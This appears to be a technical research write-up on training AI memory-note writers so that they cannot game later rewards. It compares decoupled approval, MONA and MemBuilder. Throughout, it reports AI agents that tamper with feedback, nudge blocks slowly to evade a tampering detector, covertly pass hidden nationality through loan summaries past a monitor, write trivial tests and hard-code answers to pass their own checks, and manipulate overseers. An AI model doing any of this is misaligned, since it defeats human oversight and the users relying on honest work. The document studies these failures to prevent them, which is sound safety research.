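The proof holds even if the overseer doesn't recognize tampering. In Shah's example, the overseer only has to notice that rewriting the file doesn't help the user, not that it would corrupt the ratings.

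### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also tested Q-learning with two actions. The good action had an honest rating of 1 and the tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action added 10 to the next rating. Even when the action to be rated was drawn separately from the action taken, the agent's value estimates mostly favoured tampering.

The two draws are independent at each step, but they are correlated over the whole run because the policy changes during training. While the agent prefers tampering, it mostly tampers and also mostly asks about tampering, so most of the inflated ratings go into the estimate for tampering. It asks about the good action mainly when ratings are not inflated.

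The remedy is to divide each update by the probability of asking about that action. An action that is rarely asked about then gets a larger update when it is, so the offset shifts both estimates equally on average. Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the good action was ahead more than 80 percent of the time. There were 98 such runs with the corrected version, 15 with the uncorrected version, and none with ordinary approval. DA-PG, which needs no correction, had 95.

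### Blocks that store the feedback

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that *REALab* (2020) presents as a model of tampering in real deployments. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

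A network trained on the task with secure rewards provided the ratings, and it did not penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampered if the feedback the agent received was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering (%) | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26 | 9.5 |
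| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19 | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12 | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6 | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6 | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6 percent tampering rate is presumably accidental. DA-PG tampered no more often than that. Each figure averages two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except among the standard agents, so the drop from 18 to 6 percent is unlikely to be noise. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to tell apart.

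The tampering detector had caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that it hadn't trained on. But an agent trained with a penalty for detection learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46 percent of episodes.

Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval and short-sightedness, before decoupling was added. The ordinary approval agents gathered apples until they happened to come across a block, threw it for a high rating, and went back to gathering apples. They didn't look for blocks, since nothing rewarded them for setting up later tampering. Uesato and colleagues conclude that short-sightedness may be enough when opportunities to tamper lie far from the best path. A model that writes notes has such an opportunity every time it writes one, so decoupling should matter more for memory than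 it did in REALab.

Decoupling also matters less when the overseer objects to tampering. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the network that gave the ratings had learned to avoid tampering, and every approval agent tampered in only 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling.

### Storing one note and rating another

None of these experiments involved a memory store, so what follows is an inference. After session 1, the trainer draws two notes independently from the writer. The first goes into the store, where session 2 will read it. The overseer rates the second note, and the trainer reinforces its words according to the rating, then discards the note. Session 2's score doesn't count toward the writer's reward.

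A stored note could reach the overseer quite easily. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate other systems' work, describes evaluators that build profiles of users and consult those profiles in later judgements. Suppose a stored gaming note adds 0.5 to every later rating, perhaps by recording that this user is easily pleased. The last column assumes that the writer stores each of the four notes equally often.

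| Note | Honest approval | Ordinary approval training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.125 |
| Factual | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Gaming | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| Code | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.125 |

Ordinary approval training scores the gaming note above the factual note, 0.55 to 0.20. Decoupled approval raises every rating by the same 0.125, so the factual note keeps the 0.15 lead it has under honest ratings. It also scores well above the empty note, even after the 0.01 penalty for writing. The factual note is still worth writing because the overseer can tell in advance that a later session will need to know which database the tests use. The code note gets only the 0.125 added to every rating, whatever the reader has learned.

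In the influence diagram, the rated note never enters the store, so no path runs from it through the store to a reward. A direct arrow still runs from the note to its rating, so the writer can still gain by making a bad note sound good. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same incentive remains in MONA, which combines approval with a one-step horizon.

The offset cancels only on average. In this example it is 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.22, which is larger than the 0.15 gap that training has to detect. A trainer who compares attempts in groups can avoid this noise by storing one extra note and having the overseer rate the whole group with that note in place. Every rating then includes the same offset, so subtracting the group's average removes it exactly.

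Rating each note before storing it may be simpler still. That is impractical for an agent that acts constantly, but a writer may leave only one note per session. Older notes could still influence the rating, but no note could raise its own rating. Decoupling would still be useful when ratings arrive late, such as when a user gives feedback after using the assistant for a week.

### Notes that praise their own kind

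The cancellation works only if a stored note shifts all ratings equally. But a note saying that the user was delighted to learn how the test suite works would mainly raise the ratings of other notes about the test suite. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this self-aggrandizing and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method would still work if such actions were rare enough.

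Suppose the stored gaming note adds 0.5 to the ratings of gaming notes and nothing to the others. If the writer stores it with probability g, a gaming note's average rating is

0.05 + 0.5 × g,

which exceeds the factual note's 0.20 once g is above 0.30. A writer that starts with all four notes equally likely is below that level, and its gaming notes average 0.175. That looks safe, but it isn't. The average over all four notes is only 0.094, so training at first makes the gaming note more probable along with the factual one, at the expense of the other two. Its share soon passes 30 percent, and it then overtakes the factual note. (This follows the expected updates for a writer with one adjustable weight per note.) If the gaming note instead starts at 10 percent and the others at 30 percent each, the factual note wins.

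Gaming notes are harder to keep rare when notes persist. A writer that leaves one in 5 percent of sessions has a 30 percent chance of leaving at least one within seven sessions, and one may be enough to inflate the ratings of the other notes. REALab reset the world after each episode, which undid any tampering, but Shah points out that in many realistic cases nothing would undo it. And if even a single act of tampering is unacceptable, it is not enough that training won't reinforce it afterwards.

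Some corruption removes all useful feedback, such as a stored line that makes the overseer give every note full marks. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an earlier paper on decoupled feedback, proves that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form. It then shows that learning is possible under the assumptions that some states are safe from corruption and that only a limited number are corrupt. With a memory store, the trainer can create a safe state by showing the overseer the store as it was before training began, or no store at all.

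### How past verdicts sway a rater

Recent work on language models as judges suggests that uneven offsets are common. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models decide borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims. Each request came with the written policy and three past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.6 points. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the rise was 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If notes behave like refund requests, a stored record of approval will mostly raise approval for notes of the same kind, and the cancellation will fail.

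The effect depends heavily on the rater. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but Yao and colleagues found no such effect in the largest models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and telling it to decide by the written criteria reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points.

Removing the recorded decisions doesn't make the past cases neutral either. In all six Claude and GPT models, requests did worse beside cases that clearly deserved approval than beside cases that clearly deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest's complaint that the hot water runs out after ten minutes seems minor next to a complaint from a guest who had no hot water for an entire winter stay. An overseer who sees an excellent note in the store might similarly mark down a useful but ordinary one.

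*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements that followed mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts on other items. The earlier verdicts shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average, and roughly twice as much for items the model was unsure about. Shifts of this size would not close the 0.15 gap between the factual and gaming notes. Temkit's simplest remedy is to judge each item in a fresh context. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when they were shown information about a previous evaluation, though the size of the drop varied considerably.

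A rater that searches the store for similar entries would make the problem worse, because it would retrieve a self-praising note mainly when judging another note like it. Subtracting an average can't remove an offset that differs between notes. Asadolahi and colleagues similarly conclude that when grades are inflated, a single correction applied to the whole store can't identify which entries are overvalued.

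### What the overseer has to foresee

Hiding the newly stored note from the overseer also prevents the overseer from judging the rated note redundant. *MemRefine* (2026), a method for compressing memory stores, starts from the observation that an entry's value depends on what else is stored. In decoupled approval, the same writer produces both notes, so they will match more often as the writer improves.

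Suppose a duplicate earns a rating of 0. If the writer leaves the factual note with probability f and the gaming note with probability g, the notes' average ratings are 0.20 × (1 − f) and 0.05 × (1 − g), respectively. Training then settles where these ratings are equal, at f = 0.8 and g = 0.2. The writer would keep leaving the gaming note a fifth of the time merely because it is less often a duplicate. The overseer should therefore judge the rated note as an addition to the old store.

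An overseer who sees the right store still has to predict what later sessions will need. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval and leave open how to obtain it. Their ratings came from a network that had already mastered the task, and training took about 100 million steps, so the good returns in REALab are weak evidence of how well human ratings would work. They add that decoupling can make rating harder, since the overseer has to imagine the results of an action that the agent never takes. This is less of a drawback for notes, because the overseer has to imagine their results anyway.

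Some memory systems already use a form of advance approval to decide what to store. In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model rates how likely a candidate entry is to be useful later, for example because it records a lasting preference or would help answer likely follow-up questions.

Such predictions can miss much of what later proves useful. *MemSIF* (2026) had a model rate the importance of each statement in a conversation, and later rate how useful it was for answering a particular question. Of the statement-question pairs rated highly useful, 41.55 percent involved a statement the model had first rated unimportant. The model based its first rating only on the statement and the two before it, so an overseer who reads the whole session should do better. But *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) finds that a memory's usefulness depends on the task,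 which the overseer can't know in advance.

Random misses would do limited damage. If the overseer saw no value in the factual note 41.55 percent of the time and gave it 0.20 otherwise, its average rating would be 0.117, still more than twice the gaming note's. Systematic misses are worse. If the overseer never sees the value of some kind of note, such as a record of an approach that failed, that note receives only the 0.01 penalty for writing it, and the writer learns to leave it out.

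## MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The tests of decoupled approval used a simulated world of blocks and apples. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a later method that also relies on approval, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They tried it on language models that write a text in one step and use it in the next. One of their experiments is the closest published test of what happens when a trainer stops reward from flowing through a written text.

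### Reward for one step

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i to raise the sum

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

up to the end of the episode, where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount. MONA trains the action to raise only

r(i) + A(i),

where A(i) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. In practice, the trainer splits each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies an ordinary policy gradient.

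Farquhar and colleagues use the path test for influence diagrams to prove that MONA limits the agent's control incentives. Under ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all those states and rewards. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only over r(i), A(i) and the state its action leads to directly.

The MONA paper did not study memory stores, so applying the method to notes is an inference. If each session is one step, the return for a note is the score of session 1 plus the overseer's rating of the note. The score of session 2 trains only session 2. Like a stop-gradient for text, this keeps reward from flowing back across the session boundary, but the overseer's approval also gives the writer a reason to write something. The theorem leaves one state open to influence, which here is the memory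 store just after the writer saves the note. The writer can still gain by changing what the overseer sees there, but not through anything that session 2 does with it.

MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return only when at least two steps work together. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward on its own. A gaming note is the first step of a multi-step hack, since it earns nothing until the model acts on it in a later session. If the model in session 2 thinks of hard-coding the answers without help from a note, that is a single-step hack, which MONA does not discourage.

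A trainer can also use a longer horizon, in which each action gets credit for the rewards over the next M steps plus an approval of the state reached after them. When the assistant keeps notes between sessions, this window must end at the session boundary. Without that limit, a 50-step window for a note written in the last step of session 1 would extend into session 2, and the note would earn credit for what happens there.

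### Loan applications

In the Loan Application task, a language model reads an invented application for a $5,000 loan and writes a summary of the relevant facts. The same model then sees only the summary and decides whether to accept or reject the application. This is much like one session writing a note that a later session reads and acts on.

The researchers marked each application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30 percent of these labels at random. They gave every applicant one of two nationalities according to the final label. Nationality therefore always matches the label, while cash flow matches it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A separate frozen model penalizes any summary that mentions nationality or hints at it.

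Farquhar and colleagues trained five runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and five with MONA. Both methods used the same penalty for the summary and the same reward for the decision. They differed only in whether the decision's reward also trained the summary, so the comparison isolates the effect of that reward path unusually well.

The ordinary runs scored well above 0.4, close to the maximum, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, their scores fell sharply, because the summaries in these runs were carrying nationality to the decision step. The MONA runs scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

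Checking the summaries did not prevent the hack, since the ordinary runs had the same monitor and still learned it. A trainer who scores notes for quality but also rewards them for later results should expect only limited protection from the quality score. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still passed the information on covertly. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

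The experiment also gives some evidence about leakage through shared weights, because the same weights were used to write the summaries and were trained on the decisions. Training the decision step could in principle have changed the summaries too, but nationality didn't reach the decisions in the MONA runs. This is only mildly reassuring, because if the untrained summaries revealed little about nationality, the decision step had little to learn to exploit. A memory store that already contains notes on gaming the reward would be a harder test.

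The first step's reward did not encourage the model to include useful facts, but the MONA runs still reached roughly the best score possible without nationality. The model's existing habit of reporting income and expenses was therefore good enough. This supports not training the writing habits of a model that already writes competently, at least when the later task is as simple as comparing two numbers.

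### How a private signal might develop

Farquhar and colleagues also gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen reader and compared the reader's decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary training, the frozen reader did nearly as well, so the summaries were exploiting reactions that an untrained reader already had. Later the gap widened. The researchers conclude that the model had found a better strategy in which its two steps worked together, and that the frozen reader could not follow this strategy as well.

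In the four-note example, this would be like starting near the gaming note and moving toward the code note. Training might never find a meaningless phrase, but a signal that an untrained reader already partly responds to earns some reward from the start. That signal could then become more private as the writer and reader adapt to each other.

The gap alone doesn't prove that this happened. The MONA model also had a large advantage over the frozen reader, worth about half its score, simply because it had learned to make better decisions. In another experiment, no lasting convention formed. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling, but always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers think the training set-up probably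 caused this.

### A frozen reader brings the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues got the most important result for memory by changing how they determined approval. They kept the one-step horizon, but instead of asking a model for its opinion of the summary, they had a frozen model make the loan decision from it and used the outcome of that decision as the summary's approval.

As mentioned in the discussion of context swapping, the hack returned under this arrangement. Changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decisions, even though the frozen model can't learn a private code and the writer earns nothing from its own later decisions.

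The theorem still holds, but its conclusion no longer helps. It allows the writer a control incentive over its approval, and the approval now depends on what a reader does with the text. The influence diagram has regained the path

summary → frozen reader's decision → decision's result → approval.

Memory-R1 and MGPO train their writers in much this way. That probably does little harm when the scorer compares answers with a reference, as theirs do. But the score in the loan task rewarded something the designers didn't want, as does a test suite that accepts hard-coded answers. If a coding assistant's memory writer were trained against a frozen reader on such a suite, its notes would probably develop the same problem as the loan summaries.

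### Where approval may come from

Approval must therefore not depend on what actually happens as a result of the action. It can still come from many sources, such as human ratings, a model trained to predict them, an AI applying written principles, or a long research project. In the discussion below Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Shah suggests relaxing this rule for agents that use a computer by letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that a click opens. For a note, the overseer would see the updated memory store but not the session that reads it.

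Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The second column is an inference about how each applies to notes.

| Source of approval | Version for a note |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Would this note help me do the next session? |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Would it help the assistant do the next session? |
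| Overseer asks a more powerful predictor | A stronger model forecasts the note's value |
| Overseer finishes the task and uses the result | A person or frozen reader works from the note, and the result counts |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | The current reader works from the note in a test environment |
| Agent finishes the task for real | Ordinary outcome training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. The third is riskier than it looks. If the overseer in the loan task consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. For notes, the overseer should therefore ask for a forecast of the work's real value rather than its score.

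The next table shows the writer's return for each note in the four-note example, after the 0.01 penalty for writing. The last column uses the improvement in a frozen reader's score as approval.

| Note | Overseer's judgement | Overseer misled about the gaming note | Frozen reader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factual | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Gaming | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
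| Code | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The factual note ranks first on the overseer's own judgement. In the middle column, the overseer rates the gaming note 0.30 instead of 0.05, which puts it ahead of the factual note. The overseer may do this because the gaming note looks like careful documentation of the test suite. Letting the writer explain why a note is useful would help an overseer who lacks context, but the researchers warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely.

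MONA does change which bad notes training favours. Training the writer on later scores rewards notes for gaming the suite, whereas training it on approval rewards them only for how they look, so it doesn't particularly favour notes that game anything. It may well produce notes that look impressive but help nobody. Session 2 would then be worth 0.50 to the user, which is no better than with an empty store but better than the 0.40 with the gaming note.

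### The case for using outcomes

Much current research goes against MONA's rule. According to *What Broke & Why*, the usual way to train agents on tasks with many steps is still to spread the final outcome's reward over the whole run. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) surveys attempts to credit individual steps more precisely. Several calculate a step's reward by continuing the task from that point, or by having a model look back over the finished run. If either method were used to approve notes, later results would again affect the reward for writing them.

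*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) argues that outcomes *protect* against hacking. It proposes a reward for each step of

α × p + β × Δ,

where p is a judgement of the step's quality, Δ is its estimated contribution to the final outcome, and α and β are weights. A step that merely looks good then earns less if it contributes nothing.

Whether this helps depends on the note. Suppose the writer can also leave an impressive but useless note, which the overseer rates 0.25 and which doesn't affect the score. With α set to 1 and a frozen reader, the notes earn the following, before the same 0.01 penalty for each:

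factual: 0.20 + 0.20 × β

gaming: 0.05 + 0.40 × β

impressive: 0.25.

The factual note wins if β is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range the impressive note wins, and above it the gaming note does. A mixture can therefore do better than either signal alone, but the developer has to know roughly how much the worst gaming note could raise the score. If that note raised the score to 1.00 instead of 0.90, the upper limit would fall from 0.75 to 0.50.

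### Writing the tests that grade later work

In MONA's Test-driven Development task, a model writes tests that are later used to grade its own program. In the first step, it reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, which a frozen model rewards for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem well. In the second step, it writes a program and earns reward for passing those tests, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore earn more in the second step by writing easy tests in the first. Notes that set the criteria for later work create a similar opportunity.

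Farquhar and colleagues trained ten runs with each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used an already sorted list, so the program passed all ten by returning its input unchanged. The ordinary runs earned higher rewards than the MONA runs but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The model also wrote some easy tests during the MONA runs, but MONA gave it no incentive to keep writing them.

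The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this influenced what the model tried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary coding assistants.

MONA didn't remove every way of cheating. In some cases the model wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. This is the trick recommended in the gaming note, but here it takes only one step. In this task, the penalty for length kept the trick from increasing the model's reward. Coding assistants would need a comparable safeguard within each session, since cutting the reward path between sessions doesn't provide one.

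### Horizon and noise

The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but an agent that blocks the camera first can push in two.

Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimized and how accurate the approval was. They took the approval from the value estimates of a policy that does the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Noisier approval made short-sighted agents more likely to fail, so agents needed a longer horizon to do well. But even with a lot of noise, the agent still performed well at some horizons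 without hacking.

Agents without approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval, so approval from a poor overseer can be worse than no approval.

The trade-off leaves less room for a longer horizon when agents write notes. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely use a longer horizon because the hack took longer. A note that games the reward needs only two sessions, one to write it and one to use it. The only safe horizon is therefore one session, so a developer with a poor overseer can't compensate by lengthening it slightly.

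An agent that started out always blocking the camera learned the intended behaviour under MONA in about as many steps as an untrained agent did. This is encouraging for developers whose writers have already trained on later scores.

### Learned approval

In these tests, the approval came from a policy that had already mastered the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval learned by a model. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the estimates.

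| Training | Runs with hacking (%) | Runs with intended behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' released results. The third comes from only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has no chance to hack, so the zero in the last row may only reflect too little training. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the hacking back.

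The learned approval also used a classifier specifically to recognize hacks. A real overseer may lack that help, since MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't tell that a hack is happening. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and somewhat better evidence that it is hard to make useful.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training demands much more of the overseer and has no clear safety benefit. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognize a good result, and the algorithm identifies which actions led to it. In short-sighted training, the overseer has to know in advance which actions will work. To train a system to play the board game Go this way, the overseer would need to know beforehand how good each move is.

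Ngo also argued that short-sighted training need not produce different behaviour. For any approval function M(s, a), there is a reward function that makes the same actions optimal under ordinary training:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and a′ an action available there. The agent loses in advance whatever the next step could earn, then gets it back if it acts well.

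In the four-note example, suppose γ is 1 and session 2 can earn 0.90 after the gaming note and 0.70 after the factual one. Leaving out the writing cost, the equivalent reward is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85 for the gaming note and 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50 for the factual note. Adding session 2's reward brings the totals back to 0.05 and 0.20. So ordinary training could reproduce MONA's preferences, but only with a reward that subtracts exactly what later sessions can earn after each note. This doesn't show that MONA is equivalent to training on later scores.

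Ngo limited the equivalence to training that the agent can't influence, and doubted that an agent would stumble on a way to alter its own training code. Influencing a reader is much easier, because the writer's job is to write text for later sessions.

A more troubling part of the objection is that the agent could manipulate the overseer. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and the propaganda in that prediction may persuade them. If the prediction is too vague to persuade anyone, it may also be too vague to guide the agent well. This problem seems less serious for notes about databases than for novels, because an overseer can judge such a note without imagining session 2 in detail. It could matter more for long notes about strategy.

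Ngo suggested that overseers could watch the whole run before giving approval, but recognized that this leaves more room for manipulation. An overseer who watches session 2 might notice the hard-coded answers and give the gaming note a low rating. But an overseer who notices nothing will approve of whichever note led to the best-looking result, and the loan experiment shows what a writer can learn from that. Approving a note before seeing its results is safer unless the overseer can reliably detect the hack, in which case waiting may be better.

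Finally, Ngo pointed out that an agent trained on immediate feedback may still have to reason about long-term consequences itself to predict what an overseer will approve of.

Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They say that MONA offers no guarantees, because each step of a harmful plan might look best to the overseer at the time. They also consider it reasonable to worry that a model might choose an action that commits its future selves to its own goals. Reinforcement learning under MONA gives the model no incentive to do this, but training might still select a model that does. If the model used a note to do it, an overseer would at least read the note first under MONA, but not if reward were simply cut off at the session boundary.

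The paper's case for MONA assumes that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, because one step can do less and a hack confined to it is more likely to be useless than harmful. Both assumptions seem plausible when the step is writing a short note in plain language. They are less plausible when the step is an entire coding session, which gives the model many more chances to hide something.

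### The price in performance

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on the full sum, since it isn't optimizing that sum. It will also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer could similarly undervalue a note that records an odd but effective way of working.

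The MONA paper proves that the loss need not be large if the approval is good. If approval equals the future reward an expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the future reward of the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. But "optimal" here refers to the measured reward. In the four-note example, an overseer who perfectly foresaw the test suite's score would give the gaming note 0.90 and the factual note 0.70. Foreseeing the score more accurately only makes the gaming note more attractive, so the overseer has to foresee the right thing.

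Google DeepMind (2025) presents MONA as part of its work on keeping AI systems' long-term planning understandable. But Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to need it, and recommended closer monitoring instead. They made an exception for developers who train against a monitor and can't tolerate even a few disguised failures. A developer who penalizes suspicious notes while rewarding the writer for later scores is training against a monitor, and risks teaching the writer to game those scores with notes that don't look suspicious.

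## MemBuilder: scoring a note by questions about its own session

An overseer who approves notes has to foresee what later sessions will need. A trainer can instead test a note right away with questions about the session it came from. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed such a quiz in *MemBuilder* to make training more efficient. They weren't trying to remove an incentive, but their design fixes a note's reward before any later session begins.

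### Five questions per session

MemBuilder keeps a memory of a long series of conversations. One 4-billion-parameter model writes four types of memory, with a separate prompt for each. Core memory is a short profile of the user, which the reader is always given. Episodic memory holds dated events, semantic memory holds facts about the people, places and things in the user's life, and procedural memory holds routines and instructions. The reader is given entries of these last three types only if a search finds them.

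Before reinforcement learning begins, a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Opus, reads each session along with related older memories and writes five questions with answers. About half concern only the new session, and the rest combine it with earlier ones or involve dates. During training, the writer processes the session eight times without seeing the questions. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then answers them from each of the eight resulting memories, without access to the conversation, and a judge compares its answers with the prepared ones. Each memory earns

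valid × (share of questions answered correctly) × (1 − 0.8 × ℓ),

where valid is 1 if the writer followed the required format and 0 if it didn't, and ℓ is a length penalty from 0 to 1. With four correct answers out of five and ℓ = 0.5, the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

For the profile, the length penalty starts when the text grows by more than 150 tokens in a session and reaches its maximum at 400. For the other types, the trainer compares the amount written with what an expert model wrote for the same session. There is no penalty if the amount is between half and 1.3 times the expert's, or if the two differ by less than 200 tokens. So the writer can lose reward by writing far too little, whereas the flat penalty in the four-note example always favours writing nothing. But leaving out a single note will usually make too small a difference to be penalised.

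All four types share the reward, but the trainer multiplies the update by four for whichever of the three searchable types the answering model retrieved most often during the quiz. Three graduate students checked 100 questions and found that the most-retrieved type contained the relevant information in 95 of them. In a smaller training run, the weighting raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 82.82 to 84.04 percent. It magnifies penalties as well as rewards, so the most-retrieved type also receives the largest penalty when a quiz goes badly.

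MemBuilder scores each memory session separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave every session the same score. The older memories that a session starts from also appear to be fixed before reinforcement learning. If so, no training session reads a note that the writer produced in the previous one.

### How much the quiz helped

The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered correctly from memories written by different models. LongMemEval tests an assistant's memory of its chats with a user, and PerLTQA contains questions about the lives of fictional characters. Training used only LongMemEval conversations.

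| Writer | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | PerLTQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 68.07 | 56.00 | 76.85 |
| Small model, quiz only | 79.31 | 62.75 | 82.19 |
| Small model, imitation only | 81.74 | 84.25 | 91.67 |
| Small model, imitation and then quiz | 84.23 | 85.75 | 93.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.61 | 85.50 | 92.59 |

Most of the improvement came from training the small model to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a step that needs no reward. Training with the quiz reward added another 1.5 to 2.5 points, which put the small model slightly ahead of Claude.

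Shen and colleagues argue that a single reward at the end of a long series of sessions is too sparse to learn from. They withheld the quiz reward from randomly chosen sessions rather than train a version with a single final reward. When only one session in eight received the quiz reward, accuracy on LoCoMo was 80.92 percent, below the 81.74 percent from imitation alone. They conclude that sparse reward can be worse than none and that this explains the limited gains of earlier systems.

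The experiment doesn't really support the second claim. The remaining rewards still came from quizzes on the same session, so they were rarer but no less precise. In the other seven of every eight sessions, the model still trained on format and length, which may have made the memories worse even if sparsity did no harm. The experiment also doesn't test whether later use is worth rewarding.

Other readers could use the memories too, and GPT-4.1 scored 81.51 percent on LoCoMo with them. The small model's score as a reader rose from 74.61 percent to 81.12 percent after it was trained as a writer, although nobody had trained it to answer questions. This looks like leakage through shared weights again, this time from writing to reading. It needn't involve a private code, because GPT-4.1 also did well with the same memories.

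### The incentive that remains

Shen and colleagues did not analyse incentives, so this part is an inference. The influence diagram no longer has a path to reward through session 2. A shorter one takes its place:

note → memory store → quiz answers → quiz score.

The writer can't gain by steering real later sessions, but it can still gain by steering the model that answers the quiz. Removing the gain from later sessions doesn't by itself guarantee honest notes, since a frozen model's decisions were enough to bring back the hack in MONA's loan task. It helps that the trainer checks the answers against facts about the session instead of using the score of a later task.

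If the quiz after session 1 includes a question about which database the tests need, the factual note scores 0.80 and the others score 0.50, before the 0.01 penalty for writing.

| Note | Return from the quiz | Return from session 2, frozen reader | Real value of session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factual | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gaming | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

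The factual note scores best and is the only one worth writing. The flaws in the test suite don't matter, because the writer's reward doesn't depend on the suite.

This result depends on the questions. The suite checks only a handful of cases, which is also a concrete fact, and the question writer might well ask about it if the assistant noticed it in session 1. Suppose this raises the gaming note's quiz score to 0.70. On its own, the gaming note still earns a lower reward than the factual one, 0.69 compared with 0.79. But a writer that can leave both notes earns 0.98, so training teaches it to record the suite's weakness along with everything else. The developer can look for such questions in advance, because MemBuilder's 12,000 questions were all written before reinforcement learning began, and a fixed list is much easier to screen than the notes a changing writer produces.

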